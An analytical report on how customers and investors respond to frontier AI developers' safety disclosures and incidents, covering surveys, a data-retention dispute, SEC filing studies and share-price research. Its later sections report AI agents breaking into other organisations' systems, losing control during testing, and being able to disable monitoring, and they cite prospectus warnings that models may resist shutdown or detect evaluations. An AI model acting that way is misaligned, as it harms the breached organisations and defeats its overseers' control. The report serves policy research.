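Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* includes statements from many of these customers. None mentions a safety framework, a system card or the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Anthropic chose the statements to promote a privacy product, so the banks may have asked other questions in private. Still, their published requirements closely match the existing purchasing rules.

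### What buyers say in surveys

Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms, from the first half of 2026. Some 55 per cent named reliability and false output as a top challenge in adopting generative AI, and 53 per cent named privacy and security. The most common measures of success were higher productivity, at 55 per cent, and lower costs, at 51 per cent.

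These figures need some caution. Futurum discloses that a language model wrote the article and that no editor reviewed it. The article also omits the wording of the questions. "Security" could include protecting model weights, which safety frameworks cover, but a corporate buyer more likely means the security of its own data.

Cost has become a more pressing concern, and finance directors facing large overruns have little time for system cards. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) cites a Capgemini study in which 59 per cent of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because AI costs had exceeded their budgets. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on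 Claude in one month.

None of these surveys asked buyers to rank a developer's safety disclosures against price and capability. Futurum asked about obstacles to adoption, not why a company picked one supplier over another. A company may worry about false output and still choose the cheapest model, perhaps because it expects every model to make mistakes.

Even a survey with the right question would be weaker evidence than purchases, because respondents can say that safety matters without giving anything up for it. They may also have little say in which supplier their company chooses. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes people who try Claude on their own and then promote it at work. Many employees may already depend on Claude by the time the procurement department checks the supplier.

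Ramp, which manages corporate expenses, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business AI spending it tracked, against about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Reuters cited these figures in September 2026, according to Khaleej Times, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Buyers were evidently willing to spend heavily on a new model from the company responsible. The comparison covers only two models, not each developer's total sales. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents of its own in July, so customers could not avoid the problem by switching between the two companies.

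Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40 per cent of company spending on language models, up from 12 per cent in 2023. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The gain might reflect either trust in Anthropic's reputation for safety or the particular popularity of Claude for coding, where Anthropic had 54 per cent of spending, and market share alone isn't enough to tell which.

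### Customer numbers after the July incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its customer figures show no sign of a mass departure. The number of customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 by 30 September 2026. Of the 11,900, about 1,900 brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million, according to Financial Express.

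This growth is weak evidence of how customers reacted, because seven of the nine months came before the disclosure. The count also includes every customer that spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, even if it has since left. A company that spent $120,000 between January and July and cancelled on 1 August would still have been in the September figure.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900. This figure has a similar weakness, because it can be high even when customers have left. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains that the total already accounts for those departures. Suppose 100 customers each spent $100,000 a year ago. If 20 left and the other 80 now spend $1.125 million each,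 the group's spending has risen from $10 million to $90 million, which is 900 per cent retention.

More importantly, nobody knows what sales would have been without the incidents. The published figures don't show whether Anthropic would have had the same 11,900 large customers by September or, say, 13,000, in which case it lost 1,100 because of the incidents.

Revenue growth is also hard to interpret. It slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to about 45 per cent in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The July incidents are one possible explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives others: customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's data-retention rule put some companies off using Fable. He also mentions claims that business use drops in the summer.

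Growth then picked up in October, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, although all of the July incidents were on record by then. Mowshowitz had expected a recovery because he considered the new Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available. The October increase suggests that any lasting damage from the incidents was small compared with the effect of a popular new model, though one good month doesn't prove that buyers care only about capability.

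No public report names a customer that suspended, ended or renegotiated its contract because of the July incidents. Companies seldom announce such decisions, so some may have made them quietly. Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, has been trying to reduce its use of Claude, but Khaleej Times attributes this to Meta's progress with its own models.

To test whether the incidents affected Anthropic's sales, researchers could follow individual buyers' spending before and after 30 July. If companies in security-sensitive industries cut back more than other companies that used Claude for the same work, the incidents would be a plausible cause. Comparing Anthropic's sales with OpenAI's would not isolate the effect, because OpenAI had its own serious incident in the same month.

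### Data retention for Claude Fable

Customers changed Anthropic's behaviour in a dispute over data retention, though they were objecting to a safeguard. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which Anthropic analysed their prompts and the model's answers and then discarded them. From 9 June 2026, it required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* states that the rule applied on every platform that offered these models.

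Anthropic wanted to store the data so it could catch serious misuse. An attacker might use a stolen company account to ask for help with a cyberattack in dozens of small steps that each look harmless. If Anthropic deletes every exchange immediately, its software can't connect the steps. The company promised not to train new models on the stored data.

The rule overrode terms that customers had already negotiated. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a company with a zero-retention agreement lost that protection whenever it used one of the new models, and could not opt out. Regulated businesses also had to tell their own customers that another company held their data, rewrite contracts, and follow strict rules about who could read privileged legal documents or drug safety reports.

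In a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also warned of real risks to the business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar policies. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August. Less than a month later, Anthropic revealed a compromise, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

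The competitor's offer may have hurried Anthropic, but it probably did not start the change, because the banks had already spent months working on the new design when Anthropic announced it on 1 September. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) also attributes the change to pressure from businesses that found the models hard to use with sensitive information.

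Under the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Metz reports that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot read the underlying data.

The compromise preserves much of the original safeguard, and it may extend monitoring to companies that would otherwise have avoided it. But Anthropic's staff can no longer check a suspicious conversation themselves. They depend on the customer, which may be slow to respond or may employ the attacker. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't make clear whether the software can connect activity at different companies, which would matter if an attacker spread the work across several stolen accounts.

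The temporary arrangement weakened the safeguard more clearly. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the new system was ready, and it released only an early version of that system on 23 November. For almost three months, it did not keep the data from those customers that it had described as necessary for effective detection.

This appears to be a rare case in which a safety policy affected sales. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) claims that the rule appeared in Fable 5's 319-page system card, and that Microsoft told its employees the next day not to use the model for work. The claim about Microsoft comes from a little-known website and needs confirmation. Even if it is true, the system card mattered to Microsoft because of its data policy, not its tests for catastrophic risk.

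### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

The US government, which is both a large customer and a regulator, applied a different kind of pressure. Anthropic refused to let customers use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned these events could cause material revenue losses and damage its relations with other customers.

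Anthropic held firm on two specific uses, but Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* notes that the company relaxed some of its other safeguards in the same week to stay competitive. It would therefore be wrong to blame the Pentagon for both decisions.

Any loss of business from refusing is hard to see in Anthropic's commercial sales. In April, two months after the designation, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data, Axios reported. Some companies may have admired its position and others, particularly defence contractors, may have stayed away, but the total doesn't show either group separately.

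The case is also only indirectly about disclosure. The government objected to Anthropic's restrictions on how customers use its models, which don't address the risk of a model escaping control. The case does show that a powerful buyer can punish a developer for being too restrictive, and that the developer may accept the punishment. A developer that lists such restrictions in a public safety framework could lose some customers and gain others.

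### Why buyers have limited leverage over safety

Most buyers are too small to influence a frontier developer on their own. Anthropic had about $35 billion of revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, so a customer that paid $100,000 accounted for 0.0003 per cent of it. Losing one of its largest customers would be noticeable, because five of them supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average.

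Amazon and Google have unusual influence over Anthropic, because 48 per cent of its revenue in those nine months came through their cloud services, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). But both also own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. If they pushed it to slow down for safety reasons, they could lose money in all three roles.

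Switching suppliers is also harder than the contracts suggest. A company that changes models may have to rewrite its prompts, retest its software and repeat its security checks. Suppose this costs $1.5 million, and the company believes a safer supplier would cut its chance of losing $20 million in an accident from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. Switching would save an expected $100,000 a year and take 15 years to pay for itself. Better disclosure would help the company estimate those probabilities, but the company would probably still keep its current supplier.

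Many companies depend on their main AI supplier. In a 2026 poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, 47 per cent said their business would stop functioning properly if that supplier shut off its service the next day. ITPro reports that in June the government restricted exports of Anthropic's top models, and the company could comply in time only by switching them off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams with a backup barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. He and others therefore advise customers to keep an alternative supplier ready and to ask how much notice they will get before a model changes.

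A company with two suppliers can move work between them more easily, which gives it some power over both. Buyers have already used that power to push for lower prices. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September, after OpenAI made a fivefold reduction in July. Anthropic also estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost 25 per cent less than its predecessor for typical work. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the lower price as a response to customer feedback. On the web-development platform Vercel, open models' share of text traffic rose from 13 per cent in April to more than half in August, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

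Buyers got concessions on price and data because rivals offered better terms that were easy to compare. Safety is harder to compare, because SB 53 sets no common measure for it and the leading developers have had similar incidents. A developer that spends longer on safety may even lose sales. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and the company warns in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors.

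Developers have a financial reason to listen if many customers act together. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes how Anthropic's enormous commitments to buy computing power could reduce its profits if demand slowed. The dispute over data retention brought together a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. If those customers jointly demanded confidential incident reports or full audit findings, Anthropic would find it hard to refuse.

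## Statistical studies of AI incidents, company filings and share prices

Researchers have used share prices and the risk factors in companies' SEC filings to study what investors learn about AI incidents and how they react. Investors' reactions are easier to study than customers', because share prices are public and can move within minutes of bad news, while customers seldom say why they left a supplier.

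Companies have reason to write these filings carefully, because a false or incomplete one can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025). Recent filings by Fortune 500 companies contain 13 pages about risk on average. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025), 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies call AI a material risk, up from 12 per cent in 2023. But a warning about AI is useful to investors only if it covers the kind of problem that later occurs.

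### Matching AI incidents to company filings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies' warnings do this. They collected 9,001 AI incidents, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026, from three public databases that rely largely on news coverage. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved.

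The team had to leave out most of the incidents because only 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC. For 1,901 of these, the team could compare the annual filing in force before the incident with a regular filing the company made after it.

The team matched incidents to filings by type of risk, using the 24 types in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. These types include discrimination, false information and security vulnerabilities. The researchers assigned one type to each incident and to each passage about an AI risk in the companies' risk factors. They counted a risk as disclosed in advance if the company's latest filings before the incident mentioned that type. They then checked the company's next regular filing and any special report it made about the incident.

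In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had warned of that type of risk in its filing before the incident and did so again in the filing after it. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in either filing.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
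|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The results depend heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures, which include errors, unreliable performance and successful attacks on an AI system. The figure was 2 per cent for what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

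Disclosure has improved in most other areas. The share of all incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that affected whole groups, it fell from 85 per cent before 2024 to 3 per cent since. Part of this improvement may reflect boilerplate, which also appeared in cyber risk disclosures after the SEC's 2011 guidance. A company that lists more types of risk will match more incidents, even if it says nothing useful about those risks.

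Companies rarely updated their warnings in response to a particular incident. In the 845 cases where they had already disclosed the risk and kept doing so, they left the wording unchanged 45 per cent of the time. In another 44 per cent, they changed the text but added nothing about that type of risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1 per cent, led a company to revise its warning to name the technology, product or harm involved. Tesla did this in July 2022, when it added a mention of its Full Self-Driving feature to its warning following a fatal crash. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent.

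### How reliable is the matching?

Language models did most of the classification, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the main coder and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 checking samples. A person also classified 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, and agreement with the main model was very high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages.

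Matching by risk type favors companies, because a vague sentence can count as a match. In 89 of 94 sampled matches, two independent coders agreed that the passage described the harm that had occurred, but nearly half of those passages were about the company's AI as a whole. An investor looking for a warning about the specific system would therefore find one for far fewer than half of the incidents.

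On the other hand, 24 types might be too many, so that a reasonable warning fails to match an incident because it was sorted into a closely related type. When the team used the catalogue's seven broad categories instead, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 50 to 42 per cent. It was still 26 per cent when the team counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by luck. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the risk types 1,000 times among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social system harms. In the real data, they had warned of 62 per cent of system failures and 1 per cent of social system harms, so luck doesn't explain why warnings of social system harms were so rare. The difference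 was almost as large among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, so it isn't just a matter of which companies had which incidents.

### Why some harms never reach investors

US securities law uses a test of financial materiality, which covers harm to other people only if the harm could also cost the company money. Some people argue for impact materiality, under which companies would disclose serious harm to others whether or not it affects profits. Requiring both is called double materiality.

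Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results show which harms financial materiality leaves out. A person whose privacy a company violates can complain to a regulator, sue or stop using the product, but disinformation harms the public as a whole, so few people have a claim against the company that made the AI. When companies disclosed a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. The catalogue's category for AI safety and failures included 383 disclosed incidents, and for 245 of them the matching passages named only the company as a victim.

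The team therefore favours either double materiality or public authorities that can make such harm expensive. The UK regulator Ofcom, for example, can fine online services up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Investors could hardly ignore a penalty of that size, whereas they could ignore the fines in SB 53.

This argument has two problems. The researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost, so they can't rule out that some undisclosed risks were expensive. Some companies also said little even about incidents that hurt them. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. The researchers suggest that one incident is rarely material to a company that large. If so, a very large company could leave out a failure that would alarm investors in a small AI company, even though it did the same damage to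 the people affected.

Unlike disinformation, a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would probably have identifiable victims who could sue. A developer therefore has a financial reason to mention catastrophic risks in its securities filings, although its investors would bear only part of the harm, as the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster showed.

### What companies file in the year after an incident

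Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, asked a narrower question, whether an investor could learn from a company's SEC filings that a particular incident had happened. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from one of the same databases and linked 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the following 12 months.

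Companies described the incident itself in only 4 of the 307 cases, or 1.3 per cent. In another 3 they mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation. In 278 they discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms, and in 22 they disclosed nothing relevant. The general discussion covered both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

Most of the seven more specific disclosures involved large costs or legal and regulatory proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million from closing its business of buying and selling homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment related to restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to a specific disclosure. Neither did any of the 58 incidents in which the listed company had developed the AI system but someone else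 was using it, which is the usual position of a frontier developer. This pattern might not last, because it rests on so few disclosures.

The search seems to have been thorough. For 40 incidents with no specific disclosure, the researchers read every relevant filing in full and found nothing they had missed. The classification of the three cases that involved only legal consequences is less reliable, because a second coder disagreed with it in all three.

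Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company that leaves an incident out of its filings has not necessarily broken the law. Many incidents were probably immaterial, and investors could have learned about them elsewhere, since the database is built from media reports. But the mining study suggests that it matters where information is published, because share prices responded to dangerous mines only after companies had to report them to the SEC. Most AI incidents are like those mines before the requirement, in that the facts are public but companies don't report them to investors.

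The two filing studies reached similar results but are not fully independent. Both relied partly on the same incident database, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for a large share of the incidents in each.

### How an event study works

To find out whether investors punish a company for an incident, researchers usually run an event study. They first look at an ordinary period to see how the company's shares normally move with the market. They then use that relationship to estimate what the shares would have done without the news:

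expected return = a + b × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here, a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and b is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2 and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of an incident. The shares should then fall by 1.2 per cent. If they fall by 3 per cent, the abnormal return is −1.8 per cent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return, then average it over many incidents so that unrelated news about individual companies tends to cancel out.

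The comparison is biased if the news also moves the shares that researchers use as a benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes an Anthropic announcement that was followed by falls in the shares of Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, apparently because investors expected more competition for legal publishers. An AI incident could similarly lower the shares of a developer's rivals if it made investors worry about the whole industry. If the developer's shares fell by 5 per cent and its rivals' by 2 per cent, a comparison with the rivals would show an abnormal return of only −3 per cent, understating the incident's effect on the developer.

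### Does disclosing a risk soften the penalty?

*Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, 2026) found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite the result, do not give the size of the difference. The result suggests that a company can limit the fall in its share price after an incident by disclosing the risk beforehand, which matters for the idea that disclosure disciplines companies.

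Investors may simply have priced in some of the risk already. Suppose an incident would cut a company's value by 5 per cent, and a warning persuades investors that there is a 10 per cent chance of it. They mark the shares down by 0.5 per cent when they read the warning and by the other 4.5 per cent if the incident happens. The total loss is still 5 per cent, but part of it comes earlier, while the company can still recover that part by reducing the risk, which would be good for safety. Earlier pricing could explain only a small difference in reactions, though, unless investors had thought the incident quite likely.

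A warning may also protect a company from lawsuits. Shareholders can't easily claim that a company hid a risk described in its annual report, so investors have less reason to expect a costly settlement. The warning would then reduce the company's penalty for an incident and weaken its incentive to prevent one. The protection has limits, since a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data.

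Disclosure may also have no effect, and the companies that disclosed a risk may simply differ from those that did not. In the corpus of 1,901 incidents, eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, accounted for 87 per cent of the incidents whose risk type had been disclosed. An incident that costs $500 million is 0.02 per cent of the value of a company worth $2.5 trillion, so the company's share price would barely move whatever it had disclosed. A fair test would compare companies of similar size after similar incidents.

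Researchers could separate the first two explanations by measuring how a company's share price moves when it first adds an AI risk to its filings. If investors are paying attention, the shares should fall a little. Mirova's *AI cybersecurity and digital ethics*, an asset manager's summary of academic research, reports that companies that listed AI as a risk factor later had higher tail risk, meaning a greater chance of extreme losses in their shares. This suggests that the warnings contain real information, but not that they affected the price.

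If the same effect applied to safety frameworks, a developer that described a danger fully might lose less after an accident than one that had kept quiet. That would encourage developers to disclose dangers, but it would also encourage them to take more care only if investors paid less for their shares when they first read about the dangers.

### An average loss of 21 per cent at five companies

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) examines five US banks and financial companies and finds that AI incidents led to an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04 per cent over a short period. This is a far larger loss than other research would suggest. The best estimate for a typical cyberattack, from Maréchal and colleagues, is a loss of less than 1 per cent, which may be due to chance.

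With only five companies, one bad result can determine the average. If four companies lost 5 per cent each and the fifth lost 85.2 per cent, the average change would be −21.04 per cent, although the typical loss was 5 per cent. The t-statistic would be about −1.3. To be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, it would have to be beyond about −2.8, because five results give a poor idea of how much losses vary. An average of −21.04 per cent would be significant only if the five losses were fairly similar.

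The companies may also have been in trouble for other reasons. Durongkadej and colleagues found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than those without. Shares in a struggling bank can fall sharply on any bad news, and a bank that is short of money may also spend less on checking its software. In that case, the company's problems would have contributed to the incident as well as resulting from it.

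The study also estimates that an incident reduced share prices across the financial industry by 0.13 per cent over three days. This is the kind of spillover that Brattle describes, but it is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary market movement. The five companies were also financial businesses, not frontier developers, so even a reliable estimate would be better evidence about the customers of AI companies than about AI companies themselves.

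### How a risk-premium test works

An event study measures a sudden change in price, while a risk-premium test shows whether investors demand a higher return, year after year, for holding shares exposed to a particular risk.

In theory, investors demand a higher expected return only for risks that hurt many companies at the same time, because spreading money across companies does not remove those risks. An investor with equal stakes in 100 companies loses little if one of them has an accident, and so needs no extra compensation for that risk.

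To run the test, researchers first measure how strongly each company's shares respond to news about the danger, a sensitivity known as beta. They then check whether shares with a high beta earned more on average than shares with a low one. If shares with a beta of 1 earned 0.5 percentage points more a month than shares with a beta of 0, after allowing for other known influences, the price of that risk is 0.5 percentage points a month.

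### Does AI risk carry a premium?

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) applied this test to news about AI. Shen selected 7,787 articles from 387,051 published in the *Wall Street Journal* between 2016 and 2025. Each selected article contained at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025.

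Software sorted the articles into 18 topics by which words tended to occur together, and Shen kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk. Shen compared these topics with the seven broad categories in the MIT catalogue. Four categories had enough matching news to produce a daily measure, or factor: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The AI safety and system failures category, which is the closest to the subject of frontier AI laws, did not produce one.

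Only the misinformation factor carried a reliable premium. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least sensitive shares, or roughly 6 to 7 per cent a year, after adjusting for standard influences on returns. The result was significant in all 30 versions of the main regression test, so it does not depend on one choice of time period or controls. The versions are not 30 separate confirmations, however, because they all used the same news and share prices.

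The "misinformation" factor mostly measured news about policy, so its name is misleading. Shen found that the main news on the days it peaked was about policy such as the EU AI Act, US executive orders, state laws and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen argues that this news made future regulation clearer. Some companies, especially those that invest heavily, do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for owning them.

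This explanation is plausible, but Shen arrived at it after seeing the result. If more news about misinformation had been bad for the economy, shares that rose with it would have worked like insurance, and in theory investors would have accepted a lower return on them. These shares instead earned a higher return, which fits Shen's account of policy clarity. Measuring policy uncertainty directly and predicting the sign of the premium in advance would make a stronger test.

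The lack of a factor for safety failures does not show that investors ignore them. Shen expected this category to carry no premium because most failures so far have affected only one system or company. Investors may instead account for these failures by lowering their profit forecasts. If they expect AI accidents to cost a company $10 million a year, they will pay less for its shares but may not demand a higher rate of return, in which case a risk-premium test would find nothing. Shen's data also end in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect and seven months before the attack on Hugging Face.

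Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found stronger signs that investors care about AI risk. They studied the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and compared companies by their ESG scores, which rate environmental, social and governance practices. Companies with low scores did 4 percentage points worse than those with high scores, after adjusting for how much each stood to gain from AI. The difference came mostly from the social part of the score, particularly data privacy and security. Options prices also implied a greater risk of large falls.

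Shen found no reliable premium for privacy and security, whereas Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that share prices of companies with low ESG scores fell because investors began to demand a higher return for holding them. The results may differ because Shen measured exposure by how a company's shares moved with the news, while Ceccarelli and Wang used ratings of its practices. Ceccarelli and Wang's ChatGPT result also rests on a single event, so the effect of anything else that hurt companies with low ESG scores in the same two weeks would look like a reaction to AI. If investors did reward care, they judged it from general ratings that existed before the event, not from safety documents published by AI developers.

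### Missing developers and untested documents

All these studies cover companies with publicly traded shares, and the leading independent AI developers were private during the years studied. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. TikTok, Anthropic and X came next, but the researchers had to exclude all four companies. Chincholikar and Chawla dropped 243 incidents because they involved private companies. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so future studies can include it.

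*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, as they already do for material cyberattacks. Researchers could then study dated incidents at named companies, but the requirement would not cover developers that stayed private.

The studies also don't show whether investors use the safety frameworks and system cards that AI laws require, because none of them examined these documents. Researchers could fairly easily adapt the matching method to check whether a developer's framework had mentioned a type of risk before an incident of that type occurred.

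Measuring the effect of a system card on share prices would be much harder. A developer usually publishes the card on the same day as the model, so investors react to the product and its safety results together. The effect would also be hard to detect at a very large company. Suppose a developer is worth $3 trillion and its abnormal returns are typically about 1.5 per cent a day in either direction. A one-day reaction would have to be about 3 per cent, or $90 billion, to stand out. An event study would probably miss a $20 billion fall in value caused by a worrying system card.

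## Case evidence: how investors financed AI developers after the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. That November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and OpenAI raised money from private investors. Investors could therefore consider these recent safety failures when valuing the two companies, and they supplied more than $130 billion.

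### How the incidents became public

Investors could follow most of the incidents at the time because the companies announced them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face reports a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI says on 21 July that its agents were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic reveals three breaches by its models | Voluntary announcement |
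| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | OpenAI's own report |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | *Wall Street Journal* report |
| Early October | OpenAI finds that agents it uses internally could disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report |
| 16 November | California says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | State lawsuit |

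OpenAI's August technical report gives the sequence of events in July. News reports differ on what prompted the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites, while the Press Trust of India described an agent that got around internet restrictions during training. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the October finding.

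SB 53 did not bring any of these events to investors' attention, since California keeps incident reports confidential.

During a legal investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

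OpenAI closed the first part of its fundraising ten days before the lawsuit. Those investors probably didn't know the figure when they invested, unless OpenAI had told them privately.

### Warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, became public on 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, or 28 per cent. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

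In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models might resist being shut down and new ones might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm its business through public backlash and new regulation.

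Some of the warnings concern the reliability of safety tests. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a draft that Reuters saw before the public filing. In the draft, Anthropic acknowledged that models may detect when it is evaluating them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that new abilities may go unnoticed until after release. An investor reading a reassuring system card should therefore consider that the model may have behaved better because it detected the test.

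The draft described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no figure for what Anthropic spends on it. The company had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. A shareholder interested only in profit could read this as a reason to want less safety work. But Anthropic also warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

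National Law Review quotes the passage on insurance, in which Anthropic doubted that any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders therefore had notice that the company might have to pay much of its liability from its own assets.

Anthropic also told investors about its recent failures. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reports that the company's list of risks includes models that broke into other parties' systems during tests. Anthropic had first disclosed the July breaches voluntarily, but it can be sued if the document that now includes them is materially wrong.

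A week later, Anthropic amended the filing and added a warning based on its own safety policy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company said it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. A safety framework can reach investors who never read it in this way, because once it defines a threshold, the company's lawyers have to consider whether getting close to that threshold is material. But the threshold came from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, so the warning can't be credited to SB 53.

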